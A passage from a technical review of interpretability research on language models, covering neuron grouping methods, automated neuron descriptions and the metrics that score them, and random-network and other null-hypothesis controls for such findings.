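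To name the modules, the researchers gave a language model the texts that most activated each one and asked what those texts had in common. The names include algorithmic programming, creative writing and short, direct queries. With more modules, the topics become narrower: writing at K = 10 splits into creative, formal and professional writing at K = 20. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions within the model. But dividing any varied collection of texts more finely would tend to produce narrower topics, so the pattern may come from the texts.

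Calling the modules functions goes beyond the evidence, because their names describe what the texts are about and the paper reports no test in which the researchers removed a module. A programming module might contain neurons that the model needs for programming, neurons that respond to indentation and brackets, and neurons that happen to be more active on code.

### Features made from overlapping groups

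Dividing neurons into separate modules assumes that each has one main role. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, avoid this assumption. They record the activations in one feed-forward layer for many tokens and arrange them in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximate this table as a product of two smaller ones:

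A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, meaning a pattern of activation over the neurons. Y contains the amount of each feature in each token, and these amounts cannot be negative. Suppose a layer has three neurons and two features, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A token with one unit of the first feature and two of the second has activations of (2, 3, 6). The second neuron belongs to both features, whereas a neuron can belong to only one of Yu and colleagues' modules.

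The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only Y must have no negative entries. The algorithm reduces the squared difference between A and ZY by updating Z and Y in turn. It first holds Y fixed and solves for the best Z directly. It then multiplies each entry of Y by a factor that improves the fit without making the entry negative. To keep the groups small, it sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero. The researchers choose the number of features, between 100 and 400 per layer.

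Shafran and colleagues found features in Llama-3.1-8B for things such as the word "resonate", the idea of implementing or establishing something, and historical documents. To check their descriptions of the features, they had a language model write five sentences that fit each description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This is a weak test, since a feature unrelated to its description would pass about half the time.

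The researchers also amplified each feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and used a language model to judge whether the text moved towards the described concept and remained fluent. They tested each feature at seven strengths in two directions and kept the best result. Their features scored higher than those from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that rewrite activations as combinations of many learned features. Their features also often did as well as or better than those from a method that uses labelled examples of the concept. Taking the best of 14 settings raises every method's score, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

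A test on the days of the week in GPT-2-large shows how overlapping groups can build specific concepts. The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores for the other six names. Each day's own neurons raised the score for its name, and they lowered the scores for other names in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising the score for "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly raising the score for "Sunday".

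A method that puts each neuron in only one group would have to assign the core to a single day or separate it from all of them. The weekday result is therefore good evidence for letting groups overlap. It is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because amplifying neurons after "I think that" shows only what they can make the model say. Showing that the model relies on these neurons to name a day would require disabling them on prompts where it normally names one.

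In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues tested groups of features from sparse autoencoders by removing and amplifying them. Removing a group linked to a country or to a relation such as "capital city" changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying groups produced answers suited to a different country or relation. They needed only a handful of prompts, but they focused on tasks with known concepts and relations, so their method is closer to starting from a named function.

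### Why one search finds topics and another finds words

The three searches define importance and size differently, and this largely determines what they find.

| | Shilov and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Shafran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they record | Effect on the next token | Average activation over a text | Activation on each token |
| Texts or tokens | Ten million prompts | 8,400 texts | Many tokens |
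| Groups | Thousands, across layers | 5–20, across layers | 100–400 per layer |
| Size of a group | Up to 128 neurons | Tens of thousands | A small share of one layer |
| Can groups overlap? | Only between resolutions | No | Yes |

Averaging a neuron's activity over a whole text hides operations on single words. Most long English texts contain "an" about equally often, so a neuron that acts only after "an" will have a similar average on all of them, and the remaining variation is mostly chance. A neuron that responds to code, by contrast, will be much more active on some texts than on others. Averaging therefore favours neurons that follow the topic, and requiring a few modules of equal size then groups these neurons into broad categories.

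Attribution to the next token has the opposite tendency. The subject of a text may slightly influence hundreds of predictions, but a neuron enters the top five only if it has a large effect on the current one. The top five often depend on the last few words, which determine whether the model must choose an ending, finish a phrase or close a bracket. The z-score then links neurons most strongly when they rarely enter the top five without each other.

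Shilov and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods suggests that it matters a great deal whether neurons are scored by their activation or their effect. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, the communities explained between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Ranking by gradient alone gave 6.3%, and combining the two gave 9.9%. Neurons that are active together are therefore poor candidates for small groups that control a prediction. This doesn't directly test Yu and colleagues' modules, since those are hundreds of times larger and activity might still show which neurons a broad ability requires.

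Some of the smaller communities promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. These topic communities make up 9.0% of the classified communities but account for only 3.0% of the prompts that the classified communities explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, then, some small groups follow a topic and affect the model's predictions, but they seldom determine the next word.

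## Whether a group can be given a short description that holds up

Ablation can show that a model relies on a group of neurons, but someone still has to write a description of what the group does and check it. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort their communities into types, and other researchers use language models to write and check the descriptions. These methods come from work on single neurons, where their errors are best documented.

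### From labelled concepts to written descriptions

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings the methods of 19 studies into one framework. An early one of these, Network Dissection (David Bau and colleagues, 2017), used images with each region labeled by the concepts it shows. It scored a concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the concept is present and the neuron is active, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended this to logical combinations of concepts, such as "water OR river". Combinations suit polysemantic neurons because OR can join unrelated concepts. But a long enough combination can fit almost any neuron, and is no longer a short description.

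Both methods can only use concepts that someone has labelled. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI removed this limit in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe each of some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in a sentence. Written descriptions are now plentiful. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such data, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

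### How a language model writes and scores a description

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text, and collect the passages that most excite the neuron.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, and have it write a description.
3. Give the description and other passages to a second language model, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
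4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For the last two steps, Bills and colleagues used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. This choice can hide serious errors. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on weekdays in full dates, such as "Monday, 4 May", weakly active on the names of months, and inactive on weekdays elsewhere. An explainer given only the strongest examples might describe it as "days of the week". The table compares this description with the neuron's activations on 10,000 tokens.

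| Tokens | Number | Actual activation | Prediction from "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays in dates | 20 | 10 | Active |
| Weekdays elsewhere | 20 | 0 | Active |
| Months | 80 | 2 | Inactive |
| All others | 9,880 | 0 | Inactive |

The description fits all 20 of the strongest activations. But it covers 40 tokens, and the neuron is active on only 20 of them, so the description's precision is 0.5. The neuron is active on 100 tokens in total, so the description's recall is 0.2. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), is 0.29.

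Suppose a researcher scores the description on five of the strongest tokens and five random ones. Only the months and the weekdays outside dates could reveal an error, and they make up 1% of the tokens. About 95% of the time, the random five include none of them, and the correlation is 1. The correlation over all 10,000 tokens is 0.65, which still overstates how good the description is because large activations dominate a correlation.

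### How often the best descriptions are wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a sample of GPT-4's best descriptions, 300 of the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether this text fitted the description.

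On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as responding to "color-related words" did not respond to "magenta" but did respond in a sentence about opening a bakery. Still, GPT-4's descriptions were informative, since descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. Higher-scoring descriptions were no more accurate (the correlation with F1 was −0.1), but all the scores in the sample lay between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

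Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. A neuron that doesn't activate on question marks counts against the description if it covers them and supports it if it doesn't. Testers have to decide which reading to use before computing a score, and they might decide differently.

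Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For example, if some neurons represent the year when the model completes "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers made such replacements in tasks that depend on numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as replacing random neurons did. Only neurons described as responding to numbers changed the answer more often than random ones.

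Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked them best accounted for 80% of the effect of all the layer's neurons. The layer therefore contained neurons that carried the concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them. GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old models, so the exact figures may not apply to newer descriptions, but the results show that a score of 0.8 can guarantee very little.

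### Scores that fail to detect errors

A useful score should fall when a correct description is made worse. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures for this with two tests. The missing-labels test randomly drops half of the inputs that fit a correct description, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the original set by adding random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both real ones in vision and language models and simulated ideal ones.

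They also tested the measures on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier. The last column of the table shows how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The other figures are for real neurons.

| Measure | Score fell when too narrow | Score fell when too broad | Ranking of correct descriptions |
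|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

A researcher who asks people whether the strongest examples fit a description is measuring recall, which does not penalize descriptions that are too broad. For a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs, "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet". Precision has the opposite weakness, since the narrower description "dog" is as precise as "pet". Correlation avoids both weaknesses when inputs are sampled uniformly, but not when half the sample comes from the strongest activations, as in the scores of Bills and colleagues.

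Only five measures passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a measure is reliable. The random additions are artificial, but using real broader categories instead gave essentially the same results.

Testing a description on sentences that a language model wrote to fit it has another weakness. Such tests show whether the neuron responds to the described concept, but not what else it responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that they favour descriptions that are too narrow. The check that Shafran and colleagues ran on their features has this weakness. Huang and colleagues avoided it by also searching ordinary text for unexpected activations.

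A neuron may also need more than one description. *NeuronScope* uses language models to break a broad description into separate meanings and revise each one using the neuron's activations. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tie concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, so a strong response can mean something different from a weak one. Many recent language models compute each activation as a product of two values. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that either value can be positive or negative, and that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests descriptions on the 100 inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and separately on those ranked 100 to 500. The second test would expose an error like the one about weekdays if the weaker activations fell in that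 range.

### Describing a group by its causes and effects

A description of what excites a neuron leaves out what the neuron does to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe both, and do so for groups. ADAG is an automatic system that extends the circuit tracing that the same team, Arora and colleagues, had used for subject–verb agreement. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of related prompts. On each one, keep the neurons whose attribution is above 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens.
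2. Record two lists for each neuron, which together form its attribution profile. One contains how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other contains how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of neurons, and divide them into groups by spectral clustering.
4. Average the lists within each cluster. Have one language model describe the causes and another describe the effects, producing several candidates for each.
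5. Have simulators predict the numbers in the averaged lists from each candidate, keep the candidates with the highest correlation, and combine them into a short label.

The profiles include distant tokens because nearby text often doesn't explain a neuron's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for activations only in the first three layers. A neuron's activation can also affect predictions later in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active at an earlier token.

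To compare two neurons on a prompt, Arora and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of their causes, a, and of their effects, b. This is 1 if two lists have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab/(a + b)

They then average the result over all prompts on which both neurons appear. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If the neurons have the same causes but opposite effects, the similarity is 0. The formula therefore requires neurons to match in both causes and effects, which Lange and colleagues measured separately, and it would put the two detectors for 7 in different groups.

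Arora and colleagues tested the system on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". With 64 clusters, almost no pair of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs when the researchers applied k-means directly to the profiles. However, the clusters were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and compares a neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster.

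To compare automatic and human descriptions, the researchers used eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. For causes, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language model's descriptions and 0.78 for an expert's. For effects, it was 0.81 for the model's and 0.65 for the expert's. This comparison favours the language model because the researchers used the same score to pick the best of its 20 attempts. The simulators also appear to make their predictions on the same prompts that the explainers used to write the descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that the two sets of inputs should be separate, since a description can otherwise fit accidental features of the examples.

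### Whether the labels predict what happens

Removing a cluster tests its label without relying on a simulator. The label "capital city first token" describes a real effect that holds on several prompts. On the Dallas question, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers removed the cluster, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing it on questions about Los Angeles and a city in Georgia also made the state's name the top answer, with "California" at 87.1% and "Georgia" at 96.5%.

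The label "not[southern capitals]" holds up less well. Its cluster supposedly suppresses the capitals of southern states, and removing it raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. On the Georgia question, removing it should have raised "Atlanta" if the label were right. Instead, "Atlanta" fell to 26.6%, while many other removals left it at about 34%.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give harmful medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry and doesn't remember which of five leftover pills to take. The researchers divided the relevant neurons into 20 clusters and either removed a cluster or doubled its activations. Another language model then judged 50 replies for each change. Without any change, it judged 28% of replies harmful.

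| Label | Neurons | Harmful replies, cluster removed | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

These are large effects from few neurons, although the table has no random groups for comparison, and removing the first cluster also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The labels don't always match the effects. Harmful replies became much more common without "pills safety redirect", as its label suggests. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, although its label suggests they would also become more common. Perhaps "deflection" means turning away from safety, which the label leaves open. Harmful replies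 became twice as common without "unsafe pill advice framing", although its label suggests they would become rarer.

Arora and colleagues call the 51-neuron cluster "urgent medication reminders" in their table and "medical pronouns" in their discussion. After seeing the effect of removing it, they suggest that it handles following instructions in general. ADAG is therefore better at finding groups that matter than at naming them, and a researcher who relied on the labels alone would have misjudged several of the clusters.

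### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, reverse the order by describing each member before forming any groups. They study Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using features from transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained model that uses many learned features to imitate a feed-forward layer. For each prompt, they trace the features that most influence the answer. GPT-5 mini then writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.

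GPT-5 mini then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups, leaving out irrelevant features. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges, renames or drops groups. Manual annotation can take one to two hours per prompt. The automatic version costs 3 to 6 cents for about 80 features and 61 cents for about 585.

The groups were compared with human annotations for 15 prompts. A language model described each group from its members' descriptions, and this description was then used in two tests. In feature detection, a language model had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick which five of ten texts excited a feature in the group.

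| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as human ones. The feature detection results only weakly support this, because GPT-5 mini formed the automatic groups by matching descriptions, and the test also consists of matching descriptions. People may also have grouped features by their place in the computation, which doesn't improve the score on this test. Text detection is a fairer test, and the automatic and human groups score about equally on it. Two other language models gave similar rankings when used as judges, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini judging groups it formed itself. Similar scores don't show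 that the groups themselves are similar, however. Patel and colleagues show some pairs of graphs side by side, but they don't report how often the automatic and human versions put the same features together.

A task with a known intermediate step gives stronger evidence. For 97 of 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place, the automatic groups included one for the correct state or country. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling it raised that probability, so the label named something the model used.

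The method failed on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one that works out the last digit and one that estimates the size of the answer. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition problems and obtained 1,885 groups. Of these, 65% were named for visible symbols, such as "plus signs", and 29% were named for producing a number. Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, had names that described a step in the calculation.

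The arithmetic groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues infer that such scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. This is the clearest evidence that a description can be accurate about a group's inputs and still miss its function. For example, a group can be correctly described as responding to the digit 4, but that doesn't explain how the model adds. The failure doesn't prove that the right groups are absent, since the method ignores each feature's layer and position and how features influence one another.

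Descriptions may be harder to find for ordinary neurons than for learned features. On the same 100 questions about capitals, the method placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but none among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons do not have a clean concept. However, there were about 148 neurons per question, compared with 45 features, so more of the neurons may have been marginal to the answer.

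Patel and colleagues also tried the method as a screen. They annotated 1,000 incomplete passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each result was, and examined the ten it selected, two of which they considered worth presenting. In one, the model was continuing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and groups about rivers were active although the text mentioned no water. The model produced "Fork" and went on to name a river, which suggests it had planned ahead. The researchers did not remove the river groups to test this.

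### Whether a group is easier to describe than its members

Grouping neurons could help if each one gives only a noisy signal of a concept that the group represents more clearly. This can be tested with results from Huang and colleagues, who combined the activations of several neurons with similar descriptions, using weights trained to predict whether a text fits the description, and did the same for random neurons.

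| Neurons combined | F1, neurons with similar descriptions | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The description fits the group of 16 neurons better than it fits a single neuron, but it fits 16 random neurons almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training a predictor on more numbers rather than from which neurons are in the group.

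Patel and colleagues ran text detection on single features as well as on groups. On the 15 prompts with human annotations, descriptions of single features scored 85.4% and descriptions of groups scored 83.2%. On arithmetic, they scored 81% and 70% respectively. The incorrect texts came from different sources in the two versions of the test, so small differences mean little, but neither result favours groups. A description that covers many members has to be broader, so it probably loses details that helped to identify each one.

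These tests concern what excites neurons, but the better reason to describe groups is their effects. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer as its description predicted. Removing the six neurons for "an" one at a time would not confirm a description of their effect, but removing all six does. The same is true of ADAG's cluster for capital cities, whose description made a correct prediction on three prompts. However, a description doesn't hold up just because the group is large, as the topic names of Yu and colleagues' modules show.

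No study has directly compared how well a single description of a group and separate descriptions of its members predict the effects of removing the group. A researcher could write both kinds of description using half of the prompts, then have a language model use each kind to predict how removing the group changes the answers on the other half. Including random groups and prompts on which the removal changes nothing would penalise descriptions that are too broad.

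## Checks on the measurements themselves

A high score means little if the measurement also gives high scores when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check for this by applying the measurement to a network that has learned nothing. The most direct checks use the features that sparse autoencoders learn from a model's activations, but the same reasoning applies to groups of neurons, because language models write and score the descriptions of both in much the same way.

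### Descriptions of an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each model with four altered versions:

- all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals
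- the same replacement, except for the weights that convert tokens to and from numbers
- the model's starting weights, before any training
- the trained model, but with fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that no word has a consistent representation.

Llama-3.1-70B described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated them most. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other passages activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the trained version and the three versions with random weights got similar scores, while the version with random tokens scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

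Many descriptions of features in the random models are correct. For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "papers", and its description identifies that word. A random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so a feature can detect the token even in an untrained network. The score correctly reflects how well the description matches what activates the feature, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

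Heap and colleagues found that a second measure, how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. Features of the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words. Their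 result counts against using an average description score as proof of learned computation, but they don't claim that the features of trained models are meaningless.

Descriptions of groups could have the same weakness. In Patel and colleagues' study of arithmetic, most groups were named after visible symbols, such as plus signs, and still scored well. A random network might well contain groups that respond to plus signs too. Running the same method on such a network would show how much of the score depends on training.

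Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the reverse. They kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder learns when each feature is active and which direction in the activations it represents. The researchers fixed one of these at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They report these comparisons:

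| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version with limited movement, training can still give the features a good deal of information. Their directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but that allows a similarity of 0.6 with some direction chosen by training. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These features' high scores therefore don't prove that the scores are insensitive to learning.

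Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction, because the researchers knew what the true features were.

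### The case for explicit null hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many points in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that claims about networks need an explicit null hypothesis, meaning a stated alternative in which the supposed mechanism is absent.

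One such alternative is a set of B networks with the same design and random weights. A researcher applies the whole method to each of them and computes:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Hod and colleagues similarly compare a group with 19 random groups, so a group that ranks first has a p value of 1/20. But their null hypothesis keeps the trained network and randomises the choice of neurons, so their test cannot show whether training was needed to produce the result.

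The choice of null hypothesis can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Predictions from every layer were much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than these copies, although its advantage grew in later layers.

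When the probe had to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each token, and it survives a pass through random layers.

A third experiment kept the trained token representations in Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers after them. Before the first layer, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained ones. The trained layers' advantage was clear by the end of the model, which shows that testing against a null hypothesis can confirm a finding as well as undermine it.

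*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements to methods so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity and adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to the objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. It also exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. A screen is exempt if it only suggests groups to examine, but a report of how many groups were found or how much behaviour they explain is a claim that needs a comparison.

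### Why random neurons are a weak control

Comparing a group with random neurons is a weak test if the researcher chose the group for its high attribution, as with the "an" community. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues keep 30 top neurons across the community's six layers. Six neurons drawn at random from the 86,016 in those layers would include at least one of those 30 on only about one prompt in 480.

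Suppose the 30 top neurons have unrelated functions, and removing any one of them lowers ln p for the predicted token by 0.1. If the effects are additive, removing any six of them lowers it by 0.6, while removing six random neurons lowers it by almost nothing. The six would look like an important group even though they are unrelated. Comparing them with six others from the same 30 would reveal this, since removing either set lowers ln p by 0.6.

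The stronger control can also be too strict. If a real group has 12 members and the search finds only six, the comparison neurons may include some of the other members. Removing either set could then do similar damage because both contain members of the same group. A researcher who gets a negative result should therefore test the two sets together before discarding the group.

Each control removes a different explanation for a high score:

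| Control | False positive that it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons of the same number and layer | Any group of that size in that layer would score as well | The group collects strong neurons with unrelated jobs |
| Neurons with equal activity or attribution | The individual neurons are strong | The neurons are near-copies |
| Neurons swapped between candidate groups | Any mixture of the candidates would do | The same texts happen to require several separate jobs |
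| Shuffled weights | The sizes of the weights make the network easy to divide | The clusters have no distinct functions |
| Networks with random weights | The texts, the network's design or the scoring method produce the score | Training changed the score without creating distinct groups |
| Measuring tools with random parts | The tool would score as well without learning its features | The features describe the texts better than the computation |

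No single control is enough, and some don't suit every measurement. For example, an untrained classifier's accuracy is already near chance, so removing neurons cannot lower it much. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a measure based on prediction error, which was meaningless for their random models. Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this problem because it measures any change in the predictions, whether or not they were good. Han and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2 has a similar limitation.

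### Selective neurons that hardly matter

Matching neurons on activity is important because a neuron's response to a concept doesn't show how much the network relies on it. Many studies use class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its preferred class, a, with its average on all other classes, b:

selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b)

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. If it responded only to cats, its selectivity would be 1.

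Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers by removing single neurons and by other methods. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) reports that, in these tests, networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons, but selectivity appeared useful when they removed neurons cumulatively. Redundancy could explain the difference.

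Removing neurons from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised average selectivity. They trained 20 networks for each setting. Penalising selectivity raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2% in ResNet18 and over 1% in ResNet50. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

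Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had merely moved from single neurons to combinations of them, which would matter for a search for groups. They found that even the most selective combinations had become less selective. This makes Hod and colleagues' weak results for class-specific groups less surprising, since a classifier can work well without much class selectivity in its intermediate layers. The finding doesn't extend to all kinds of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which removing neurons selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones.

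Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of neurons instead of single neurons. For each class and each layer of AlexNet, they divided the neurons into four bands by how much more they responded to that class than to others, then split each band into four by average activation. This gave 16 groups of equal size. They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

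Removing the most selective and most active group did by far the most damage. Removing it from one layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but "junco", a small bird, never fell more than 60 places in any layer. Removing selective groups with low activity had little effect. The same kind of group was the most damaging to remove in three other networks, but some other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

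Hayne and colleagues also trained probes to recognise each class from each group. Probes accurately predicted the target class even from groups that responded much more to other classes, yet removing those groups by setting their neurons to zero did not harm the network's recognition of the target. A probe can use a neuron's low activity to identify a class, just as it can use high activity. But setting a neuron to zero when it is already almost inactive barely changes it, so the experiment does not prove that the network makes no use of low activity. Removing highly active neurons is more likely to have an effect, because zero is further from their normal values.

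### Zero, average and alternative activations

What an ablation measures depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Replacing it with zero removes everything the neuron contributes. Replacing it with the neuron's average activation removes whatever is specific to the current input. Replacing it with the activation from another input removes only the difference between the two inputs.

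The table describes three invented neurons in a model that answers "are" after a plural subject or solves a subtraction problem. The last three columns show how much each method changes a neuron's activation.

| Neuron | Current | Average | Alternative | Zero | Average used | Alternative used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Active on any subtraction | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
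| Active only for singular subjects | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

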